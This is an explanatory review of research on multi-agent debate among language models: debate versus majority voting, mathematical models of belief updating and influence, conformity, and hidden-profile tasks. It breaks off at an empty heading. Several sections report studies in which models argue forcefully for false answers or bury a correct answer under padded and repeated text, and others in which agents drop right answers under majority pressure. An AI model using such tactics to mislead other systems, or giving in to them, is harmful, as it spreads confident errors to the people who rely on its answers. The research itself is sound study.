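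In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate numbers such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students answered each question five times, revising at the same time instead of in sequence, and some saw other people's estimates between attempts. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. Suppose three people guess 100, 200 and 600, and each moves halfway to the average of 300. Their new guesses are 200, 250 and 450. The average is still 300, but a true value of 550 would now lie outside the range of guesses instead of within it.

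Discussion worked much better in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018). A live audience of 5,180 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then, for some questions, in groups of five that discussed and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Two differences from the Swiss experiment probably matter: people could exchange reasons as well as numbers, and the groups didn't hear one another, so a mistake in one group couldn't spread to the rest.

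### One round of debate, step by step

Multi-agent debate gives models the chance to exchange reasons, but usually puts them all in one group. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested a standard version with five copies of the same model:

1. Each copy answers the question separately. Because the models sample their words at random, the answers can differ.
2. A program writes a new prompt for each copy. The prompt contains the other four responses, the copy's own previous response and the original question. It tells the copy to use the opinions as advice when revising its answer.
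3. All five copies answer again at the same time.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for as many rounds as the experimenter wants, then takes a majority vote of the last answers.

In a sparse version, each copy sees only some of the others' responses. In a centralized version, one copy reads all the responses and writes the updated answer. A plain vote skips the discussion and counts the answers from step 1.

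The method used to extract answers from the models' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With an extraction method from earlier research, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, which made correct answers easier to detect, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore have come from scoring errors.

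### Why the average belief may not move

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why debate might not help. Each copy keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one to the matching count for each. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities.

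Suppose a copy has $S$ counts in total and a share $p$ of them are for the right answer. It now reads $n$ answers. If the copies in the group have an average belief of $p$ in the right answer, then on average $np$ of those answers will be right. The copy's expected new belief is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p$$

The belief can go up or down in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale.

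For example, suppose each of five copies starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If three of the five answers are right, every copy's belief in the right answer stays at 6/10. If four are right, it rises to 7/10, and if two are right, it falls to 5/10. These changes cancel out on average.

Discussion makes the final vote slightly less accurate. Before discussion, the majority of the five copies is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. The copies have all updated on the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

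The theorem requires each copy's belief to match the average belief of the copies it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The condition can fail when the copies are arranged in a ring and each reads only its neighbors, or when the models differ. For example, if a weak model and several stronger ones read one another, the weak model should improve, but the stronger ones may get worse.

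A more important limitation is that the copies in this model only count answers, so they can't notice that one argument contains an arithmetic error and another doesn't. The theorem therefore shows that debate needs more than counting answers to be useful, but it doesn't prove that debate is useless.

### Five agents against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, math problems, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. They tried three forms of debate, each with two, three and five rounds. The table gives average accuracy.

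| Model | One agent | Worst debate variant | Best debate variant | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.655 | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.567 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

Voting beat every debate variant on average, and the centralized variants did worst. The models were small even for their time, with seven and eight billion parameters. In a few tests on larger models, the gap between voting and debate was smaller. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate variant scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the best debate result was within about a point of voting on each of four benchmarks.

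The averages combine question types that gave different results. Most of Qwen's deficit came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, voting scored 99%, while the debate variant with the best overall score got 76%. On the five multiple-choice sets, that same variant averaged 1.3 points more than voting. Llama's debates scored below voting even on those sets, by about 1.4 points. Each set had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

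The models' accuracy was also less stable than the theorem predicts. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but the average debater was right only 54% of the time in the first recorded round and 49% in the fifth. If the first recorded round comes after the first exchange, as these numbers suggest, then reading the other responses lowered accuracy sharply, and comparing only the recorded rounds misses most of the drop. On formal logic, Qwen's debaters fell from 49% to 40% over the five rounds. Neutral mixing of answers doesn't explain these drops. The models may have handled the longer prompts badly, or given up correct answers too easily.

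### Confidence and more varied first answers

Debate can do better than the theorem predicts if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the models give right answers an average confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong answers an average of 5. If each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, about 71% of the new evidence favors the right answer, so the group's belief in it should rise. If the confidence scores were reversed, only about 48% would favor the right answer, and the group's belief in it should fall.

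Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that belief in the right answer rises on average during debate when models' confidence tracks correctness. Because models tend to be overconfident, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to report more accurate confidence scores and to use other models' scores. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

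They also tried starting debates with more varied answers. They drew ten samples and picked five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of taking the first five. The share of debates in which at least one starting answer was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

With both changes, debate beat an ordinary majority vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points and about 2.4 on average. Some of this gain came from the extra training. When Zhu and colleagues trained the models to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence, results were about 2.0 points lower for Qwen and 1.3 lower for Llama. Those differences are a better estimate of what confidence contributed than the full gain over majority vote.

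More varied starting answers helped less by themselves, with an average gain of about one point over voting and worse results than voting in 5 of the 16 comparisons. Selecting for variety discards information about how common each answer was. If eight of ten samples agree, that agreement may be evidence that their answer is right, but the selection overrepresents the other two. A right answer that only one model gives is useful only if the other models can recognize it.

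### Training models to criticize

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extended the counting model to include criticism. After reading the group's answers, each agent also examines the arguments and adds counts of its own. Let $\delta$ be how many more of these extra counts go to the right answer, on average, than the agent's current belief would give it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=p+\frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

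where $C$ is the total number of counts added in the round. If criticism is no better than the agent's existing belief, $\delta$ is zero and the martingale returns. If it is better, belief in the right answer rises. But the gains shrink each round because $S$ keeps growing, and the agents' errors become more alike as they read the same material. Accuracy should therefore rise at first and then level off or fall. Liu and colleagues saw roughly this pattern on three of their four sets of math problems.

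The training meant to improve $\delta$ had a model answer a problem several times, then showed it two of its own solutions, usually one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. The model then answered again and was rewarded for being right. The baseline was a model trained on the same problems without this practice. Each test used five agents and one round of debate.

With ordinary training, Qwen3-8B scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% by debate, a loss of 0.6 points from debating. With the new training, it scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% by debate, a gain of 4.9 points. The gain from debate also rose from 0.1 to 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.8 to 1.7 for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Better criticism seems to explain most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, though its first answers also improved.

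Debate still wasn't clearly the best way to use the trained model. A plain vote over 32 samples per problem, or four on the easiest set, averaged 65.0%, which is higher than the debate score. But on most sets the vote used about three times as many responses as a five-agent debate, which uses ten. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation.

### When a minority has the right answer

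A vote can't choose a right answer that only a minority gives, but a debate might. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide questions into three groups: those where the vote is right (a share $V$), those where someone has the right answer but the vote is wrong ($H$), and those where nobody has it ($M$). The gain from debate is

$$\text{gain}=HR+MI-VL$$

Here $R$ is the share of outvoted right answers that debate recovers, $I$ is the share of questions debate solves when no model started with the right answer, and $L$ is the share of correct majority votes that debate overturns. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the majority is right on 70, only a minority is right on 15, and no model is right on the remaining 15. If $R$ is 40% and $I$ and $L are both 5%, debate produces a net gain of 3.25 correct answers. If $L$ is 10% instead, it produces a net loss of 0.25. Debate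 can therefore lower accuracy even when it often recovers correct minority answers, because there are usually many more correct majority votes to overturn.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument or only to the number of agents who support an answer. In debates that contained both right and wrong answers, they kept the question, the candidate answers and the agent's first response fixed, then showed the agent either a correct argument or a wrong one of the same length, with all stated answers removed. In all four combinations of model and question set, the agent's odds of favoring the right answer over the other answer were at least seven times higher after the correct argument than after the wrong one. This is good evidence that the models use the content of arguments. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy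 from 32.5% to 65.5%. That result is less informative, since three messages supporting a wrong answer might have been persuasive too.

The gains in full debates were uneven. To get more varied agents, Zhao and colleagues made copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, and chose four whose answers complemented each other. Debate among these copies averaged 76.2% accuracy for Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples from the original model. But 4.2 of those 4.6 points came from one set of 60 questions on morals, where accuracy rose from 30% to 63%. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rose from 58.2% to 61.5%, even though debate did worse on both sets of math problems.

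Long debates can also eliminate right answers. In one test of four Qwen3-4B copies on 300 questions, the first vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one copy was right 84.0% of the time. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The vote had improved by four points, but whenever it was wrong, no copy had the right answer for a better judge to choose.

### Debating only when a model is unsure

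Debate can turn correct answers into wrong ones, so it may help to use it only on questions a model seems likely to get wrong. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) had one lead model answer first. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer showed low confidence, the system asked another model to criticize the answer, then asked for further help if the lead model's confidence was still low.

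On three sets of math problems, this method beat a vote of seven samples by up to 2.2 points and never did worse. Its larger benefit was using fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the MATH-500 problems, it scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per question, while voting scored 86.4% with 5,200 and an ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. The method depends on how well the leader's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. Across two models, answers with the highest confidence were right 85.5% of the time and those with the lowest about 51%, so confidence was a useful signal but missed many mistakes.

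Yoa and colleagues compare the martingale result with a more optimistic one. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, T. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat voting if at least one first answer points strongly to the truth and the agents' responses provide independent evidence. The second condition is hard to meet, because samples from one model share many errors and, after the first round, the agents also repeat what they have read.

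### Groups that improve and groups that lock in

Experiments with larger groups seem to give conflicting results about where discussion leads. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. On math questions with two possible answers, each agent first saw a worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise of its own. Each message stated a position and one reason for it. Some links between agents were friendly and others unfriendly.

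For all four models in the main experiments, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. The study fitted a formula that predicts each agent's next opinion from its own leaning and its neighbors' opinions. Agents with the right answer had the most influence in that formula. This may be because their reasons were better, but the agents also got eight more chances to solve the problem. Having isolated agents answer the same number of times would show how much the discussion added.

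Discussion also moved opinions on questions with no right answer. El and colleagues found that majorities on political statements shifted from left to right more often than from right to left. Agents also became more committed to their positions, both on these statements and on questions with a right answer. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence that a group is getting closer to the truth.

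In *One Axis, No Brake*, a July 2026 study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, Hu found much worse results for groups that started out mostly wrong. The study used multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right ended with the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The gap on ARC was even larger. The tipping point came when roughly 36% to 39% of agents were right at the start. It was below half probably because wrong answers can split across several options.

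The obvious remedies didn't work. Neither using 24 agents instead of 6 nor hiding the agents' confidence made much difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. When only a minority of agents was correct, it lost at least 71% of the time, though there were few such cases.

Hu also explains why it is hard to block only the harmful changes of mind. A change is harmful exactly when the model's first answer was right, so a filter has to identify right first answers. Hu measured how well signals such as stated confidence could tell right first answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and questions, but in a simulation a filter needed about 0.96 to prevent the collapse. The models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46,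 no better than guessing. Less one-sided pressure did help, since models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other agents were unanimously wrong as when they were divided.

These failures don't necessarily mean that discussion did worse than voting. If most agents start with the same wrong answer, a vote would produce that answer too. But a 7 to 5 vote at least shows the user that the answer is uncertain, while after discussion the agents may agree on the same wrong answer 12 to 0.

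In a September 2026 study that replayed human deliberation with groups of language models, the model groups agreed more than the people did, but they were often wrong.

The hopeful and discouraging results can both be true, partly because El and colleagues mainly looked at the overall change in accuracy, while Hu separated groups by whether their initial majority was right. Suppose 70 of 100 groups start with a right majority and 30 with a wrong one. If discussion corrects 10 of the wrong groups and misleads 3 of the right ones, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 77%. But 20 of the 30 groups that started wrong are still wrong, and probably more confident.

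The type of question and the information agents exchange probably matter as well. A math solution often contains steps that another model can check, so one good argument can outweigh several bad answers. A common misconception is harder to correct if all the models learned it and none of them has new evidence. In Hu's tests of individual models, each model saw how many others had chosen each answer, and sometimes how confident they were, but saw no arguments, so those tests measure social pressure more than the benefits of reasoning together.

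To test this directly, researchers could give the same models both kinds of question, showing some groups full arguments and others only vote counts. They would count how many answers discussion corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong, then compare the result with a vote using the same amount of computation. If discussion works mainly by letting models check one another, full arguments should help most on questions where a minority starts with the right answer and the others can verify it. If vote counts alone produce the same changes, the models are mostly following the majority.

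## What gives one model more sway than another in a discussion?

When a group of models talks its way to an agreement, some members' starting views usually count for more in the result than others'. The DeGroot model shows how the pattern of listening alone can produce that difference. Each participant $i$ gives a fixed weight $w_{ij}$ to the belief of each participant $j$, including itself, and its weights add up to one. In every round it replaces its belief with the weighted average:

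$$b_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)$$

If everyone hears from everyone else, at least through intermediaries, and someone gives weight to its own view, the beliefs converge on a single value. That value is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and the weights in it are the influence weights $\pi_j$. They add up to one and satisfy

$$\pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i\,w_{ij}$$

A participant's influence is therefore the sum of the attention it gets from each listener, multiplied by that listener's own influence, so attention from an influential listener adds more.

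Suppose model A puts a weight of 0.8 on its own belief and 0.1 on each of B and C. B and C each put 0.5 on A, 0.25 on themselves and 0.25 on each other. The formula gives $\pi_A=0.8\,\pi_A+0.5\,(1-\pi_A)$, so A's influence weight is 5/7, and B and C have 1/7 each. If A starts with a belief of 0.2 and B and C start at 0.8, their beliefs change as follows.

| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
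| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| End | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The plain average of the starting beliefs is 0.6. Most of the shift away from it comes from the heavy weight A puts on its own belief, and the rest from the extra weight B and C give A. If B and C weighted every model equally while A kept its self-weight of 0.8, the group would settle at 0.43. If A weighted every model equally while B and C still favored A, the group would settle at 0.54. Changing these weights gives no model new evidence about the question.

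### Hearing the same view twice

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) studies persuasion bias, which is people's failure to account for repetition in what they hear. This bias gives well-connected people extra influence, even if they are no more accurate than anyone else.

For example, models A and C might each exchange views only with B. All three are equally well informed, and in each round each model takes a plain average of its own view and the views it receives. After one round, B holds the average of all three starting views, which is the best estimate available, so B should stop updating. But in the second round B averages in the new views of A and C, half of which came from B. B treats these views as new information, so its own starting view now makes up 4/9 of its current view instead of 1/3. By the time all three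 agree, B's starting view makes up 3/7 of the group's answer.

A standard multi-agent debate creates the same opportunity for double counting, because each round's answers already reflect the previous round's.

### When a large group is wise

Repeated averaging can lead a group to an accurate judgment. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves this for people who each start with an independent, noisy signal of the truth and then average repeatedly, as in the DeGroot model. The opinions in a large group converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

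A central hub breaks this condition. Suppose a hub gives half its weight to itself and splits the other half among 100 members, who each give half their weight to themselves and half to the hub. The hub's influence weight is then 50%, and each member's is 0.5%. The hub would still have 50% with a million members, so adding members could never bring the group's typical error below half of the hub's. Small prominent groups can have the same effect. Jackson and Golub (2020), in a shorter version of the paper with the same title, add that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it converges to the truth.

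Evidence can also be lost when some participants start with no opinion. They adopt the first opinions that reach them, so an informed participant's weight depends on how many of them it reaches first. If only two of ten equally connected participants have evidence, and one of them is first to reach seven of the eight without evidence, it gets about 80% of the influence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that a network may then reflect only a fraction of the evidence it would otherwise pool.

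Golub and Jackson's condition also assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is often untrue of language models.

### Staying tied to a first view

In the DeGroot model, A's weight of 0.8 applies to whatever A currently believes. It slows A down, but A still drifts away from its starting view. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a permanent tie to that view:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

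Here $s_i$ is the participant's starting belief, and $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness, the share of each new belief that comes from the starting one. The rest is an ordinary weighted average, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on the participant's own current view.

Even slight stubbornness can eventually decide the outcome if no other model is stubborn. Suppose A starts at 0.2, B and C start at 0.8, and all three give every model's belief equal weight, but A has a stubbornness of 0.1. The group can settle only at 0.2, so A ends up with all the influence. The group moves there slowly, though. Its average falls from 0.6 to only 0.54 after five rounds, and to 0.27 after fifty. A short debate therefore limits a mildly stubborn model's influence.

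If all three models have a stubbornness of 0.5, they never agree. A ends at 0.4 and the others at 0.7, and the average remains 0.6. Stubbornness gives a model extra influence only when the others are less stubborn.

### Do language models follow these formulas?

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues) compared the DeGroot model with 80-round discussions among 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. Each agent's prompt specified its starting stance and how much weight it should put on its own previous view. A separate model scored how favorable each message was.

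The DeGroot model predicted how quickly the agents would agree, but not what they would agree on. Its forecasts of whether opinions would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favor of Bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted toward support. Copies of one model probably share a leaning on such topics, and that leaning influences every agent in every round. Over 80 rounds, it can outweigh starting stances that came only from a prompt.

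*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* reports a much better fit for the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Five agents running the same model spent five rounds discussing questions with known answers. Most groups had different roles or communication styles, such as a mathematician or a careless student. The researchers chose the stubbornness and listening weights that best reproduced each debate, and the formula's typical error was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

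This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, because fitting a formula to a finished debate is much easier than predicting a new one. For five agents, the Friedkin-Johnsen formula has 25 adjustable numbers, and the best-fitting values changed from question to question. The formula can still describe these debates, which makes it useful for measuring influence. The agents usually agreed by the last round, and a few held most of the influence. The most stubborn agents tended to have the most influence, although the formula partly guarantees this, as the example with A shows.

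### Larger models and expert titles

Minegishi and colleagues ran a naming game in which no label was correct. The strongest model in each family won most often, followed by the medium one and then the small one. When three models of about the same size from different families played together, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, which is too even to identify a leader.

Minegishi and colleagues trace larger models' advantage to how models use their memory of the labels they have heard. If 60% of an agent's memory is one label, the agent could use that label 60% of the time. According to their fitted formula, the smallest of three Gemma 4 models would use it about 72% of the time, and the largest about 77%. This small gap affects every exchange, and the largest model's label won 78% of the three-way games. A larger model's agents keep repeating their own label while it still fills most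 of their memory, so the others hear it more consistently.

Longer memories strengthened this effect in the open-weight families. The largest Qwen 2.5 model beat the medium one in 56% of games when agents remembered six labels, and in 92% when they remembered forty. Memory length had no clear effect in games between GPT-5 and its smaller version. The researchers estimated each model's tendency to repeat the majority from the same games they wanted to explain, so they have not yet shown that the measure can predict the outcome of a new game.

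Larger models may gain influence mainly because they are harder to sway. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of right answers to multiple-choice questions. Weaker models gave in more often whichever model was arguing, but the persuading model's ability made little difference. Wrong arguments succeeded 3 to 10 percentage points less often when the models being persuaded reasoned before replying. Similarly, in the naming game, the smaller models' agents moved most of the way to the larger model's label, while the larger model's agents moved much less.

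Expert titles had less effect in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), which had networks of 48 agents judge statements about which drugs treat which conditions. In some runs, every agent used the same general model. Other runs also included models with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. All the models had 8 billion parameters. In each round, the agents saw their neighbors' titles and how many neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but no arguments.

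Giving identical models different titles made them change their answers more, but had no statistically significant effect on how far the group moved toward agreement. Matching the titles to the models' real training had no detectable effect either. When specialists were present, lasting differences between agents explained only about 6% of the variation in influence with random titles and 3% with matching ones. But the specialists could not show what they knew, so a discussion with full arguments might produce larger differences.

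### Length and repetition

Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested why arguments are more persuasive when they include a model's visible reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with other text and measured how often the listening model switched from its right answer to the wrong one.

| What came with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.3% |
| The model's own reasoning | 65.8% |
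| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Filler produced about four fifths as much gain as real reasoning, so most of the effect came from length. Repeating the conclusion worked even better, which is persuasion bias within a single message. But the listening models also responded to content. Another model's reasoning made the argument less convincing than no reasoning, probably because it often pointed to a different answer.

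The right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so the exact percentages may partly reflect a preference for options in certain positions. When the researchers swapped the two options, the percentages changed but the differences between models followed the same pattern. A prompt that told models to look for unsupported claims made them harder to mislead, but Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that it can also make them resist good arguments.

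Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found a less regular effect of length. One agent neutrally explained a true answer, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third acted as judge. All three agents used the same model in each debate, and they tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit from 30 to 300 and measured the share of the judge's total confidence that went to false answers. For most models, this share was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above that, it rose for some models and stayed low for one.

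Agarwal and Khanna gave both sides the same word limit, so the true argument could always be as long as the false one, but Zhao, Li and colleagues lengthened only the false side's message. Together, the two studies suggest that the advantage comes from saying more than the other side, and that long arguments are less of a problem when both sides can make them.

### Confidence

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, confidence was among the best predictors of an agent's influence. The researchers measured it by how much an agent's first answer concentrated probability on one option instead of spreading it evenly. An agent's confidence relative to that of its most confident rival predicted influence better than its confidence alone. For example, being 80% sure may be enough to lead a hesitant group, but not a group with a member who is 95% sure.

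A statistical model that used confidence, agreement with the group and similar traits explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It also predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential, but always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, because only one in five agents is the most influential.

Confident agents were also more stubborn and more often right, so these results don't show that confidence causes influence. But the roles in the prompts also changed agents' influence, which suggests that how sure an agent sounds has some effect of its own.

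In Agarwal and Khanna's study, judge models chose between a true answer argued neutrally and a false answer argued forcefully. The judges were usually less confident when they chose the false answer, so low confidence gave some warning of a mistake. But one model, Phi-4, reported fairly high confidence even when it was wrong. Because only the false side argued forcefully, the study can't show how much of the false side's success came from style. That would require a comparison in which the true side argued forcefully and the false side neutrally.

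### Persistence

Stating an agent's current answer in its prompt can make the agent much more likely to keep that answer. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about climate after reading other agents' messages. When the prompt included the agent's current answer, the odds of the agent giving a particular answer were almost seven times as high if that was its current answer as if the other one was. Without that line, the agent had no record of its answer. Two debate systems that use the same model can therefore distribute influence differently just because only one of them includes each agent's previous answer in the prompt.

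Some persistence is useful. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed. In one arrangement, a central agent combined its own judgment with those of the other six. With GPT-4o, the central agent was right 69% of the time when its own judgment had no weight, 82% when it had a weight of 0.75, and 77% when it ignored the others. Even at a weight of 0.75, the central agent's own view made up only a third of the total if all seven were equally confident, because each of the other six counted for 0.25.

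Han and colleagues report standard errors of up to nine points, so the difference between 82% and 77% could easily be chance. They also tested groups with no center. When each GPT-4o agent heard from two others instead of all six, the group took longer to agree (5.1 rounds instead of 3.4) and was slightly less accurate (79% instead of 85%). But Han and colleagues warn that denser connections make it easier for a group to become confident in a wrong answer.

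### How many messages, and how the claim is worded

Fukushima measured Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 31,824 prompts with different mixes of messages and found that each message had less influence as the number of messages grew. An agent that treated every message as separate evidence would instead move as far for the twelfth message as for the first. One formula that fits the data divides the weight of each message by $1+0.9k$, where $k$ is the number of messages. Under this formula, twelve messages on the same side have only about 1.9 times as much influence as one.

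This limits the influence gained by sending many messages, but it doesn't correct for persuasion bias, because the discount depends on the number of messages, not on whether they repeat one another. Twelve independent findings lose as much weight as twelve copies of one finding.

Fukushima then used these measurements to predict that groups of 32 agents would stop settling on wrong answers if each agent read fewer than about 6.4 messages per round on average. With less to read, each agent should rely more on its own leaning, which favored the right side on the claims used for the measurements. The prediction failed. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right, the right side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

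The message weights were accurate, but the agents leaned differently on the new claims, and in these groups the wording of a claim had more influence than the majority. Llama 3.1 8B tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted. Four of the claims were false, and the groups mostly ended up accepting them, with an average of 0% to 43% of agents judging them correctly. When Fukushima reworded the same claims as their negations, making them true, 98% to 100% of agents ended up judging them correctly.

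Qwen3-8B did not simply follow the assertion. Fukushima tested single Qwen3-8B agents to predict which side groups would settle on and how many agents had to start out right. The predicted pattern matched in 15 of 16 conditions. Single-agent tests of Llama 3.3 70B found no clear bias toward assertions, but Fukushima ran no group discussions with that model.

### Does influence follow competence?

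Unequal influence is useful if the best-informed models have the most. In the three-model example, A's influence weight of 5/7 came only from who listened to whom. But that weight would be exactly right if the three were estimating how often a coin lands heads, and A had watched 50 tosses while B and C had each watched 10 different ones. A would then hold 50 of the group's 70 observations. A smaller advantage in knowledge wouldn't justify so much influence. If A had watched only 22 tosses, the group's estimate with these weights would be no better than a plain average, and with fewer than 22 it would be worse.

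The potential gain is larger when each member is an expert on different questions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* considers five agents answering questions with four options, where each question has one expert and the other agents have no idea. The expert gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the others give it 25%, so a plain average gives it only 38%. Following a single agent gives better probabilities than averaging as long as the group picks the wrong agent less than about 68% of the time. This high tolerance for error depends on the other agents being undecided, and a confidently wrong agent would do much more damage. The plain average also still ranks the right answer first, so finding the expert doesn't help someone who only needs the top answer.

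In the study's real debates, agents that gave the right answer a higher probability tended to have more influence, and the groups often did better than an average of their members' first answers.

El and colleagues found that agents with the right answer had the most influence. But Fukushima reanalyzed their groups, looking at how each agent's next answer depended on the messages it had just read, and found that messages supporting the right answer carried no more weight than messages supporting the wrong one in any of the four models. The agents' own leanings explained the groups' movement toward the truth. Each message gave only one reason, so more competent agents may still have more influence when agents can check a full argument, as in *When Debate Helps*.

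## What happens when only one model holds the decisive evidence?

A vote can pick the wrong option when each member of a group has seen only part of the evidence, even if every member is honest, competent and equally influential. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben, and every fact below matters equally.

| Fact | Favors | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has more experience | Ana | all four agents |
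| Ana interviewed better | Ana | all four agents |
| Ana can start immediately | Ana | all four agents |
| Ben did better on the work sample | Ben | Agent 1 |
| Ben's last project came in under budget | Ben | Agent 2 |
| Ben speaks the main client's language | Ben | Agent 3 |
| Ben's former team wants Ben back | Ben | Agent 4 |

Each agent has the same three facts in Ana's favor and a different one in Ben's, so Ana wins the vote 4 to 0. But together the agents have four facts in Ben's favor and three in Ana's. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help. If each fact doubles the odds of the candidate it favors, every agent puts the probability that Ana is the better choice at 80%, so the average is also 80%. Pooling all seven facts would lower it to 33%. The average gives each shared fact full weight but each private fact only a quarter, because a private fact affects one of the four judgments.

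Sometimes a single fact is decisive. If only Agent 1 knew that Ana had made up a previous job, that fact might outweigh all the others, but Ana would still win the vote 3 to 1.

### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

Social psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced it to study how groups pool information. Discussion could bring out the private facts, but shared facts are more likely to come up because more members can mention them. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up at least once with probability $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, while a private fact comes up only 30% of the time. On average, the discussion contains 3.6 mentions of facts that favor Ana and 1.2 of facts that favor Ben. A listener who judges by the number of mentions will think the case for Ana is three times as strong.

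First impressions can make this worse. Stasser and Titus explain that partial information can give group members a preference they wouldn't have if they knew everything, and that this preference may then bias what they discuss. An agent that already favors Ana has little reason to bring up Ben's work sample.

People often fail these tasks. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a 2012 meta-analysis that found that groups discussed far more shared information than unique information. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts.

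### Groups of models on the same task

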